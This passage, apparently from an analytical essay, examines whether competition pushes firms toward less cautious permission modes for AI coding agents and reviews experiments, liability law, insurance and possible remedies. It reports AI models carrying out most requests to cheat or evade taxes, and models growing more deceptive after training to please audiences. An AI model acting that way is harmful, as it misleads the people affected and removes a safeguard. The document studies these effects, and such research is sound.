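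The study would look for firms that sharply increased their use of bypass mode, for example from under 10% of sessions to over half within a month, and track their direct rivals from six months before the change to six months after. The control group would be firms of similar size, with the same agent and similar earlier settings, none of whose direct rivals had made such a change. Suppose the share of sessions in bypass mode rises from 20% to 32% among the tracked rivals and from 20% to 27% among the control firms. Trust, fatigue and better models should affect both groups, so the estimated effect of a direct rival's change is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points.

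Two rivals might both loosen their settings because the same client demanded faster work, not because they were competing with each other. Anthropic's change of default offers a way to separate these causes. New sessions on its Team plans moved to auto mode from 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in until their own default changed, which Anthropic planned for the following month. Some Enterprise customers compete mainly with firms on Team plans, so their rivals' default changed first for reasons unrelated to any client. If those customers opted in sooner than Enterprise customers whose rivals were also on Enterprise plans, competition would be a likely reason. However, a month is a short time for a firm to lose a bid and react, and the test would concern auto mode, which may be the safer choice.

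A study needs a separate control group to test for imitation. This group could be firms in the same city that sell to entirely different clients but might hear about the change from the same engineers and conferences. They would serve the same purpose as the counties to the side of the wind in the dicamba study. If they loosened their settings as much as the direct rivals did, the practice would be spreading by word of mouth.

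The logs could also show where in a firm the change happens. Competition should loosen settings first on work for contested clients, and later or not at all on internal maintenance, while fatigue should affect both. It would also help to know who made the change. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied far more between developers than between kinds of task, so the study should follow the same people over time. Otherwise, a firm that hired a few engineers who give agents more freedom could be mistaken for one that had responded to a rival.

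The study would need many firms. If 20% of control firms loosened their settings within six months and a rival's change raised that to 25%, it would take about 1,100 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the change raised it to 30%, about 290 per group would be enough. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because firms that share a rival aren't fully independent cases.

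The clearest evidence against the competition hypothesis would be that exposed firms loosened their settings no more than control firms did, with enough data to rule out even a small effect, such as 2 percentage points. The hypothesis would also be weaker if exposed firms began loosening before their rivals did, or if firms that merely had contact with the rival responded just as much. A finding of no effect would mean little if loosening hadn't made the rival faster, or if the exposed firms hadn't yet lost any work. The researcher should therefore check delivery times and lost bids before concluding that competition doesn't matter.

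## Experiments that isolate the effect of rivalry

Experimenters can randomly give some people a rival and let others work alone, whereas researchers who study real firms have to search for control groups. Any difference in how cautiously the two groups behave then comes from the rivalry. Few experiments on AI and competition make this comparison, so their results depend heavily on what the experimenters varied.

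### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants from the online platform Prolific, 44% of them South African. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's position and earlier choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

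In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 points if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

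The table shows each player's expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) if both stuck to one choice. The last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round of the actual experiment.

| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
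| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 10%, players earn slightly more if both are always Unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, both would be much better off Safe, and a player who is always Unsafe against a Safe rival would also earn less than by staying Safe. However, players could mix their choices, and one who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would beat a Safe rival by half a step, with a setback risk of only 10% even in the riskiest group. That player could expect about 99 points instead of 59. This temptation makes the two riskier versions resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

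Fernández Domingos and Han compared the 60% and 90% groups, as planned, and found no difference. Before the race, each participant also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The opponent's most recent choice was a better predictor. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This result came from an unplanned analysis. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

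The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The rules also gave players who were behind a special reason to gamble, because players who went on to lose couldn't suffer a setback.

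Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the Unsafe choices were due to rivalry. It would have needed another group that played for the same prize against a fixed target.

The participants also played developers, not users. Two software firms bidding for one contract are in a similar position, since only one gets the work. But a firm's agent can delete a database whether or not the firm wins the contract, so falling behind doesn't protect it from accidents. Firms also can't usually see each other's permission modes, which makes it harder to respond to a rival's choice. A person's general willingness to take risks was a poor predictor of how they acted in the race, and this is the result most likely to apply to users. If it does, a firm that hires cautious managers may still end up with aggressive settings.

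### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

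People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one model did. Some participants almost never chose Unsafe and others almost always did, but how often each model chose it stayed within a fairly narrow range at a given level of risk. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people's choices fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum setback risk was low and almost never when it was high.

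The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues told some of them how the company's executive felt about risk, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The appetite for risk that people had shown beforehand made almost no difference to their choices. An instruction influences choices much more strongly than a personal trait does, so the comparison doesn't mean that models have stronger risk preferences than people.

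Some models may not have followed the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, most of which are much newer and probably better at arithmetic.

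The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies in the race grew. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding a company also changed the payoffs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

The narrow range of each model's choices matters if users let an AI system choose its own settings. Suppose a thousand software firms each ask an AI system which permission mode to use. If managers chose instead, some would be bold and others careful, and growing competition would probably change the mix gradually. But if most of the firms relied on the same model, they might all receive the same answer. If that model switched as sharply as Claude Opus 5 did, a small change in the apparent risk could change all their settings at once. A new version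 of the model could have the same effect, even if competition hadn't changed.

This uniformity could help in a coordination game, because a shared model could recommend a cautious setting to every firm at once. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would gain by telling its own copy to be less cautious, and the models in the experiment responded strongly to such instructions.

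### Choosing profit with nobody to beat

People can also choose an aggressive setting when they have no rival. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some of the 597 Americans in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three interfaces to instruct a machine to report for them.

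| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without having to write a rule that tells it to report a 6 when the die shows a 1.

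Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away from full accuracy counted as a cheat. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the main results also held when the researchers looked at how much people over-reported.

Of the controls in these experiments, the dial is closest to a real safety setting, because the user picks a point on a scale and software works out what to do. Participants did not compete with each other. Each person's bonus depended only on their own reports, so the transfer in the payoff test was zero. Among people who used a machine, the type of control alone therefore changed the share who were honest from about 75% with written rules to about 15% with the dial. If firms in competitive markets tend to buy products with vaguer controls, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the controls for the effect of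 competition. However, the maximum bonus was only 60 cents, and cheating carried no risk of an accident.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in a tax-evasion task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. If they don't, a firm that wants to cut corners because of its rivals will lose the safeguard of employees who are reluctant to do so.

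Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they let artificial agents act for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss. That game rewards cooperation, whereas the die task gave participants no reason to be honest except their conscience.

### Training models to win customers, voters and attention

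Besides changing settings, a user can train a model on the outputs that win business. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how such training affects the honesty of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model played twenty customers, voters or readers, each with a different life story, who commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of them preferred. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed with its untrained version on new material, and a third AI model checked the results for false or harmful content.

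The table gives the results for the second form of training. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
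| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts won more readers and became more accurate. El and Zou emphasise percentage increases, which can sound more alarming than the underlying numbers. For example, a 14% rise in misleading pitches from Llama means about 27 in 1,024 instead of 23. Their summary sets that 14% beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different forms of training. The largest change, a near tripling of false content in Qwen's social media posts, is harder to dismiss.

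The gain in persuasiveness extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred product descriptions from the trained version of Llama to those from the untrained version in 56% of 925 cases.

The rise in dishonesty was less consistent. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described only by traits such as age, education and income, the models again became more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average and populist campaign language by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. The amount of dishonesty the training produces therefore depends on the audience. El and Zou also point out that real customers might know enough to punish a false claim, which the simulated ones could rarely do.

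The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't isolate rivalry either. A company with no competitors could train a model to please customers in the same way and might get the same false claims. Qwen's sales pitches support this suspicion, because they became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. To separate the effect of rivalry from that of training to please customers, El and Zou would need to train another copy of the model on how much customers like each pitch on its own.

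### Forty-five experiments on competition and morality

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether competition makes people behave worse, possibly because each team set up its test differently. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design their own experiments, each comparing a competitive group with a control group. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs they received and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 that were ready in time.

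On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If half of people would choose the worse of two options without competition, an effect of this size would raise that share by about 4 percentage points.

The effect varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of such designs. For the same yes-or-no choice, the effect in 95% of designs would fall between a 21-point worsening and a 12-point improvement. Four of the 45 experiments gave clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and one gave clear evidence that it made behaviour better.

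Most of the experiments, with about 400 participants each, were too small to detect an effect of average size. So a single experiment of this kind is weak evidence about competition in general, whatever its result. Other teams rated the quality of the designs, but these ratings did not explain why the results differed.

Rivalry could affect safety settings more than the average effect in these experiments. The experiments concerned moral behaviour, while a firm often keeps a cautious setting simply to protect its own data. The participants also competed for small sums. A software firm that may lose its largest client has much more reason to change its behaviour, but also much more to lose from an accident.

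### An experiment with real users

The best available estimate of the effect of rivalry is therefore small on average and uncertain in any particular situation, and it concerns behaviour other than choosing AI safety settings. The other experiments report larger numbers, but none compares people who have a rival with people who don't. The most useful missing experiment would randomly assign rivals to real users and record which safety settings they choose.

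The participants could be freelance programmers who already use a coding agent. Each would do the same paid jobs, with a free choice of permission mode, under one of three arrangements:

| Group | Payment | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | The same for all acceptable work | None |
| Target | A bonus for finishing within a set time | None |
| Contest | A bonus for finishing before another programmer | One, chosen at random |

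The organisers would set the target so that about half the programmers met it, which would make average pay in the target and contest groups equal. They would set the fixed fee at the same average. If the contest group used bypass mode more than the fixed-fee group, the difference would be the full effect of competing for work. Comparing the target group with the fixed-fee group would show how much of that effect comes from being paid to be fast.

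The programmers would have to lose something when accidents happened, unlike Anthropic's paid testers. The organisers could keep backups of each project and deduct the cost of any repairs from the programmer's pay. They could also tell a random half of the contest group which mode the rival was using. If programmers loosened their settings only when they knew a rival had done so, publishing firms' settings could make the problem worse.

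The experiment could be fairly small if the effect is large. If half the fixed-fee group used an aggressive setting, about 95 programmers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Detecting a rise of 4 points, the average that Huber and colleagues found, would take more than 2,000 programmers in each group.

After several jobs, programmers in the contest group could vote on whether to require everyone to use a cautious setting for the remaining jobs. The organisers would enforce the majority's decision to give people a reason to vote for what they really wanted. The votes of those who had chosen bypass mode would be the most informative.

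## Remedies that leave the choice with users

The organisers of an experiment can enforce a vote for cautious settings, but competing firms usually have nobody to enforce one. A government could impose a minimum level of caution on everyone. Short of that, courts, insurers, clients, vendors and the firms themselves can make the cautious setting more attractive while leaving each user free to choose. Whether this works depends on which part of the payoff they change.

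### Making users pay for the harm they cause

A firm that must fully compensate other users for the harm it does them turns aggressive only when r + t > h + e, not whenever r + t > h. Full compensation therefore solves the problem of spillover harm but does not address the transfer, so a dilemma remains whenever r is below h + e by less than t.

With r = 1, t = 3 and h = 2, the result depends on how much harm there is to pay for.

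| Spillover harm | Gain from turning aggressive without liability | Gain with full liability | Result with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 2 | 1 | Both firms still turn aggressive and earn 8 each |
| e = 3 | 2 | −1 | Both stay cautious and earn 10 each |

The law doesn't make a firm compensate rivals for clients it wins fairly. Requiring this would be a bad idea, because it would also punish firms for doing better work.

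Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. In the example with e = 3, the dilemma disappears only if they succeed more than two thirds of the time. In a survey Zorz reports, 84% of security leaders said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes. These figures aren't success rates in court, but they are relevant because a victim often depends on the other firm's records. Liability gives that firm a reason to keep poor records, though a court could respond by holding missing records against it.

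Some firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose e = 3 comes from a 1% chance of an accident that costs other firms 300. A firm that owns only 100 can pay at most 100, so liability adds at most 1 to its expected costs, and it still turns aggressive.

If liability is failing, claims will be rare compared with known accidents, and aggressive settings will be most common among firms with little capital. Liability can also fail because the wrong party pays, as in the dicamba lawsuits, where the manufacturers paid instead of the farmers who sprayed the herbicide.

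### Liability for AI agents in 2026

American courts mostly apply general rules of contract, negligence and agency to AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a California law, enacted in 2025, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, so the problem of proof remains. The firm expects disputes to depend partly on what permissions and access a company gave its agent, so the permission mode would be evidence in court.

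*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that Congress has passed no comprehensive law on agents. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower law focused on transparency.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement in July 2026 that is likely to influence courts but doesn't bind them. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the taskforce concludes that a firm can't be vicariously liable for an AI system as it is for an employee, because an AI system is not a legal person. A victim usually has to show that a person or firm was careless, for example in how they used the system. The taskforce sees room for claims where several careless parties contributed to a harm that none of them could have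 caused alone. Such claims could help people harmed when several firms' agents together overload a server.

Negligence law may be weakest in the most competitive markets, because courts judge care partly by what competent firms normally do. A setting that most of a market has adopted under pressure could come to look reasonable. The taskforce also warns that professionals could be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

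The European Union has strengthened claims against producers rather than users. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and that victims need to prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. But an agent that works as designed in a mode its user chose unwisely may have no defect. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in July 2025.

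Contracts push costs in the other direction, onto customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS objects that such terms leave small firms with risks they can't absorb. For safety settings, one advantage of these terms is that the cost falls on the firm that picks the permission mode.

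### How insurance could price settings

Insurance can make the problem worse if every firm pays the same premium whatever its setting. With r = 1, t = 0.5 and h = 2, firms stay cautious without insurance, because a firm that turns aggressive alone loses 0.5. If an insurer pays for all accidents, that firm gains 1.5 instead. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms turn aggressive and the insurer then has to raise each premium by 2 to cover the claims, which leaves each firm with 9 instead of 10.

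If the insurer instead charges 2 more for the aggressive setting, the firms stay cautious. Premiums like this turn a rare loss into a regular bill, which helps when managers underestimate *h*. They also help with firms too poor to pay for an accident, as long as the law or their clients require them to be insured. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have insurance. But a premium that reflects accidents doesn't remove the transfer.

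An insurer has to know which settings a client uses before it can base the premium on them. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI". But permission modes should be easier to check than most AI practices. An insurer could ask clients to lock their agents' settings, as OpenAI does for its own staff, then inspect the logs and reduce the premium.

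### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many general liability insurers prepared to exclude AI from their policies instead of pricing the risk. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published its exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

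Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are regulatory filings, not policies, so they don't show how many firms have lost cover. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Beazley clarified its cyber policy in September 2026 by adding terms on AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Accidents are harder to cover because cyber policies usually pay after a security breach, but an agent can expose data using access that its owner deliberately gave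 it.

An exclusion can encourage some caution, because a firm without cover pays for its own accidents and so has more reason to avoid them than a firm whose insurer charges a flat premium. But the victims of a firm with little money may get nothing. The broadest exclusion also doesn't reward care, since it can apply to a contractor who used AI for a single estimate.

Specialist insurers come closer to basing their prices on what firms do. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Beazley's underwriters now ask clients how they govern their AI. Harbor, a start-up that had raised $10 million by October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could see the permission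 mode directly, but it would still have few past claims on which to base a premium.

Competition between insurers may weaken this remedy. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced strict security requirements. An insurer that asks hard questions about agents could likewise lose clients to one that doesn't. The clearest sign that the remedy had failed would be two firms paying the same premium for the same work done in different permission modes.

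### Disclosure and certification

Disclosure can reduce the transfer, *t*. With r = 1 and h = 2, firms stay cautious once *t* falls below 1. Suppose an aggressive firm wins 3 from clients who want speed but loses 2.5 from clients who have learned how it runs its agents. Its transfer is then 0.5, so it does better by being cautious.

Clients will react this way only if an accident would hurt them. A client has a reason to care about the permission mode if its data might leak, but not if the main harm is an overloaded server that slows down other firms.

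Clients also have to understand what they are told. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who write about agents that favour their makers' products, argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative they can switch to. A bank that hires software firms usually has all of these, while a shopkeeper who needs a website may have none.

Judging by the gap between 84% and 49% in Zorz's survey, a firm's own word is weak evidence. An annual inspection isn't much better, because an engineer can change Claude Code's mode with one keyboard shortcut. A useful certificate would require settings that staff can't override and logs that an outside auditor samples. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify how firms manage AI, and speed up work on the standards those organisations would apply.

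Certifying that a person approves every action could do harm, because it would steer clients away from firms that use auto mode, which stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test. Certifiers should therefore judge a firm by how well its checks perform in tests, not by how often its agents ask for approval.

It is an open question whether clients would pay for caution in AI agents. If certified firms win no more bids than other firms and can't charge more, clients don't value the certificate. If certified firms have as many accidents as other firms, the certificate doesn't measure safety.

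### What a vendor's default can do

A default changes what users do when they don't make a decision, but by itself it changes none of the four quantities. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and Team plans in August 2026, users who had never chosen a mode got it without having to do anything. Those who had chosen another default kept it, although some received a one-time prompt to switch. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on these plans. Employers can also set defaults, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

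Competing users may still switch away from the new default, because a firm that gains 2 by being aggressive gains just as much after the change. Claude Code's old default was to ask for approval, yet 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told it to stop asking about a shell command. Most of them may have been tired of the questions, but a firm that is losing bids has a stronger reason to change the setting.

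Defaults are more powerful in a coordination game. In the earlier example, in which the aggressive setting also protects its user, cautious firms do better than aggressive ones as long as fewer than a third of firms are aggressive. If a vendor moved 80% of firms to the cautious setting on the same day, none of them would have to go first, and none would gain by switching back.

Vendors also compete, so they are unlikely to choose a default that slows their customers down. Anthropic's new default removed questions, and the company advertised it partly as a way to get more work done. If a cautious default is failing, users will steadily switch away from it, fastest in markets where firms bid against each other. For auto mode, the measure to track is the share of sessions that start in bypass mode.

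### Checks that cost less time

A faster check reduces both *r* and *t*, since both come from the time a firm saves by skipping it. Suppose a new check takes a fifth as long, and *r* and *t* shrink in proportion. With *r* = 1, *t* = 3 and *h* = 2, the advantage of skipping the check falls from 4 to 0.8, which is less than the expected loss, so firms keep the check. Faster hardware similarly reduced the advantage of skipping risk checks in trading.

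Auto mode is the closest example among AI agents. The software company Gusto adopted it because constant permission requests were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Since mid-May 2026, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, although this doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. The classifier uses a little extra computing for each action, and in August Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team users for it.

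Technology that makes the aggressive setting safer can backfire. With *r* = 1, *t* = 0.5 and *h* = 2, both firms are cautious and earn 10. If better models reduce *h* to 1.2, each firm gains by turning aggressive, and both end up earning 9.8. Accidents are now rare enough that firms will risk them to win clients, but they still cost more than the extra work is worth. Both firms are better off aggressive than cautious only when *h* falls below 1, assuming they do no harm to others.

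If bypass mode stays just as popular once checks take almost no time, users weren't choosing it mainly to save time. They may be avoiding checks that block too many harmless actions, a problem that faster checks wouldn't fix.

### Agreements among rivals

An agreement changes what each firm expects the others to do, but it changes none of the four quantities unless it includes a penalty. The next table shows a large market in which three quarters of firms pledge to be cautious and the rest stay aggressive. It uses the earlier figures for a coordination game (r = 1, h = 2, e = 3, with protection for aggressive firms) and for a prisoner's dilemma (r = 1, t = 3, h = 2). Business won and harm suffered depend on how many firms are cautious and how many are aggressive. Without a pledge, every firm earns 9.

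| | Firms that keep the pledge | Firms outside it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 9.25 | 9 | Outsiders want to join |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9.25 | 11.25 | Members want to leave |

Firms that compete for years can sometimes keep cooperating despite the dilemma by threatening to turn aggressive if anyone cheats. In a market of two firms, a firm that cheats earns 2 more each month than under the agreement until its rival notices and responds. After that, each earns 1 less than under the agreement. A year of undetected cheating therefore takes two years of retaliation to cancel out, and detection could easily take a year because rivals can't see each other's permission modes. An auditor with access to the logs would make cheating less attractive by detecting it sooner.

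A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough firms have signed it. Signing early is safe because a firm keeps its current settings until the pledge takes effect. The National Popular Vote compact between American states works this way. Its members promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once they together hold a majority of all electoral votes.

In the coordination game, the pledge should take effect only once more than two thirds of firms have signed, and after that it needs no enforcement. In the dilemma, a conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only cautious firm but not the temptation to stay out, since each firm would like the others to reach the target without it. Requiring every firm to sign removes that temptation, but any one firm can then block the plan by refusing. The members also need a penalty for cheating that is larger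 than the 2 a month a firm would gain by it, such as the loss of a deposit.

An agreement is breaking down if its members run their agents with fewer checks on contracts they have to compete for than on internal work. If prices rise and accidents don't fall, the agreement may have become a cartel.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, and they judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. They would probably judge a pledge to keep agents in a sandbox by its effect, but a pledge to spend at least two weeks on every job would come much closer to an illegal limit on output.

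Firms can't defend an agreement simply by arguing that competition makes them careless. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence for assuming that competition itself was harmful. Software firms would have to show that their agreement improves competition, for example by giving clients a reliable standard for comparing suppliers.

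A group that sets standards for AI agents should also publish its technical reasons and prevent one faction from controlling the vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let stand a judgment against makers of steel conduit who had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve production or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, technical standards normally raise no concern if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and firms are free not to comply. The freedom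 not to comply does no harm in a coordination game, but it would allow the agreement to collapse in a prisoner's dilemma.

The guidelines give more leeway to sustainability standards, which can bind the firms that join if the standards meet further conditions. It is unclear whether caution with AI agents would qualify.

In both places, the safest agreement covers a specific protection, such as the sandbox, and does not cover prices, delivery dates or clients. An independent auditor should hold the logs so that rivals don't see each other's business information. American firms that find even this too risky can instead jointly ask the government for a compulsory rule, since antitrust law generally protects such requests.

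## How to design a mandatory floor

When competing firms can't hold each other to a cautious setting, a government can require one. A mandatory floor is a minimum level of caution that every user in a market must keep, or equivalently, a cap on aggressiveness. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for such a rule in a 2017 paper on self-driving cars.

### One ethics setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller considered crashes in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone but can affect who dies. Each owner could choose a personal ethics setting, or the state could require the same setting in every car. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recounts their argument that even owners willing to sacrifice themselves for a larger number of people would eventually see that selfish owners were taking advantage of them. They would then choose selfish settings too, and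 more people would die. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the government should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected, most easily through a binding standard for manufacturers.

An example shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a car must either kill its only passenger or hit another car and kill the three people in it, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the four seats. The table gives a person's chance of dying in such a crash.

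| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 25% | 100% |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0% | 75% |

The selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 25 percentage points whatever the other owners choose, but everyone's risk is three times as high if every owner chooses it. Car owners don't compete for customers, so this dilemma comes entirely from spillover harm.

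People's stated views only partly fit the argument. Bracanović quotes a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and others, in which participants tended to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, although each had a reason to ride in a car that protected its passengers. But they also disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise casualties, and were less willing to buy a car subject to one. Unlike the hockey players, they might therefore vote against the rule. The rule could even increase deaths if it put enough people off self-driving cars that were safer than human drivers.

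Others object that a mandatory setting takes away freedom of choice. A German government ethics commission warned in 2017 that the state would paternalistically prescribe the "correct" ethical course. One reply is that citizens could vote to give up some freedom in return for a lower risk of death, but Bracanović answers that a majority can be morally wrong. A better reply is that the choice isn't private, because the owner's setting also determines whether strangers die. The objection is stronger when an aggressive setting mainly endangers the person who chose it.

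Bracanović would give cars no ethics settings, meaning no rule for choosing one life over another. On this view, a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to save the owner, and a mandatory one uses a few people as a means to save many. The mandatory setting is like a surgeon's killing a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients. Bracanović adds that people would live in fear if they knew any car might sacrifice them. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but thinks the moral damage outweighs this.

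A car with no ethics setting still does something in such a crash, perhaps braking in its lane. Manufacturers could also sell cars that protect their passengers, unless the law stopped them, and Bracanović quotes a thought experiment in which customers rush to buy such cars. A policy of no ethics settings would therefore have to be compulsory too. On fear, Bracanović offers an analogy with the surgeon but no evidence about how passengers or pedestrians would feel.

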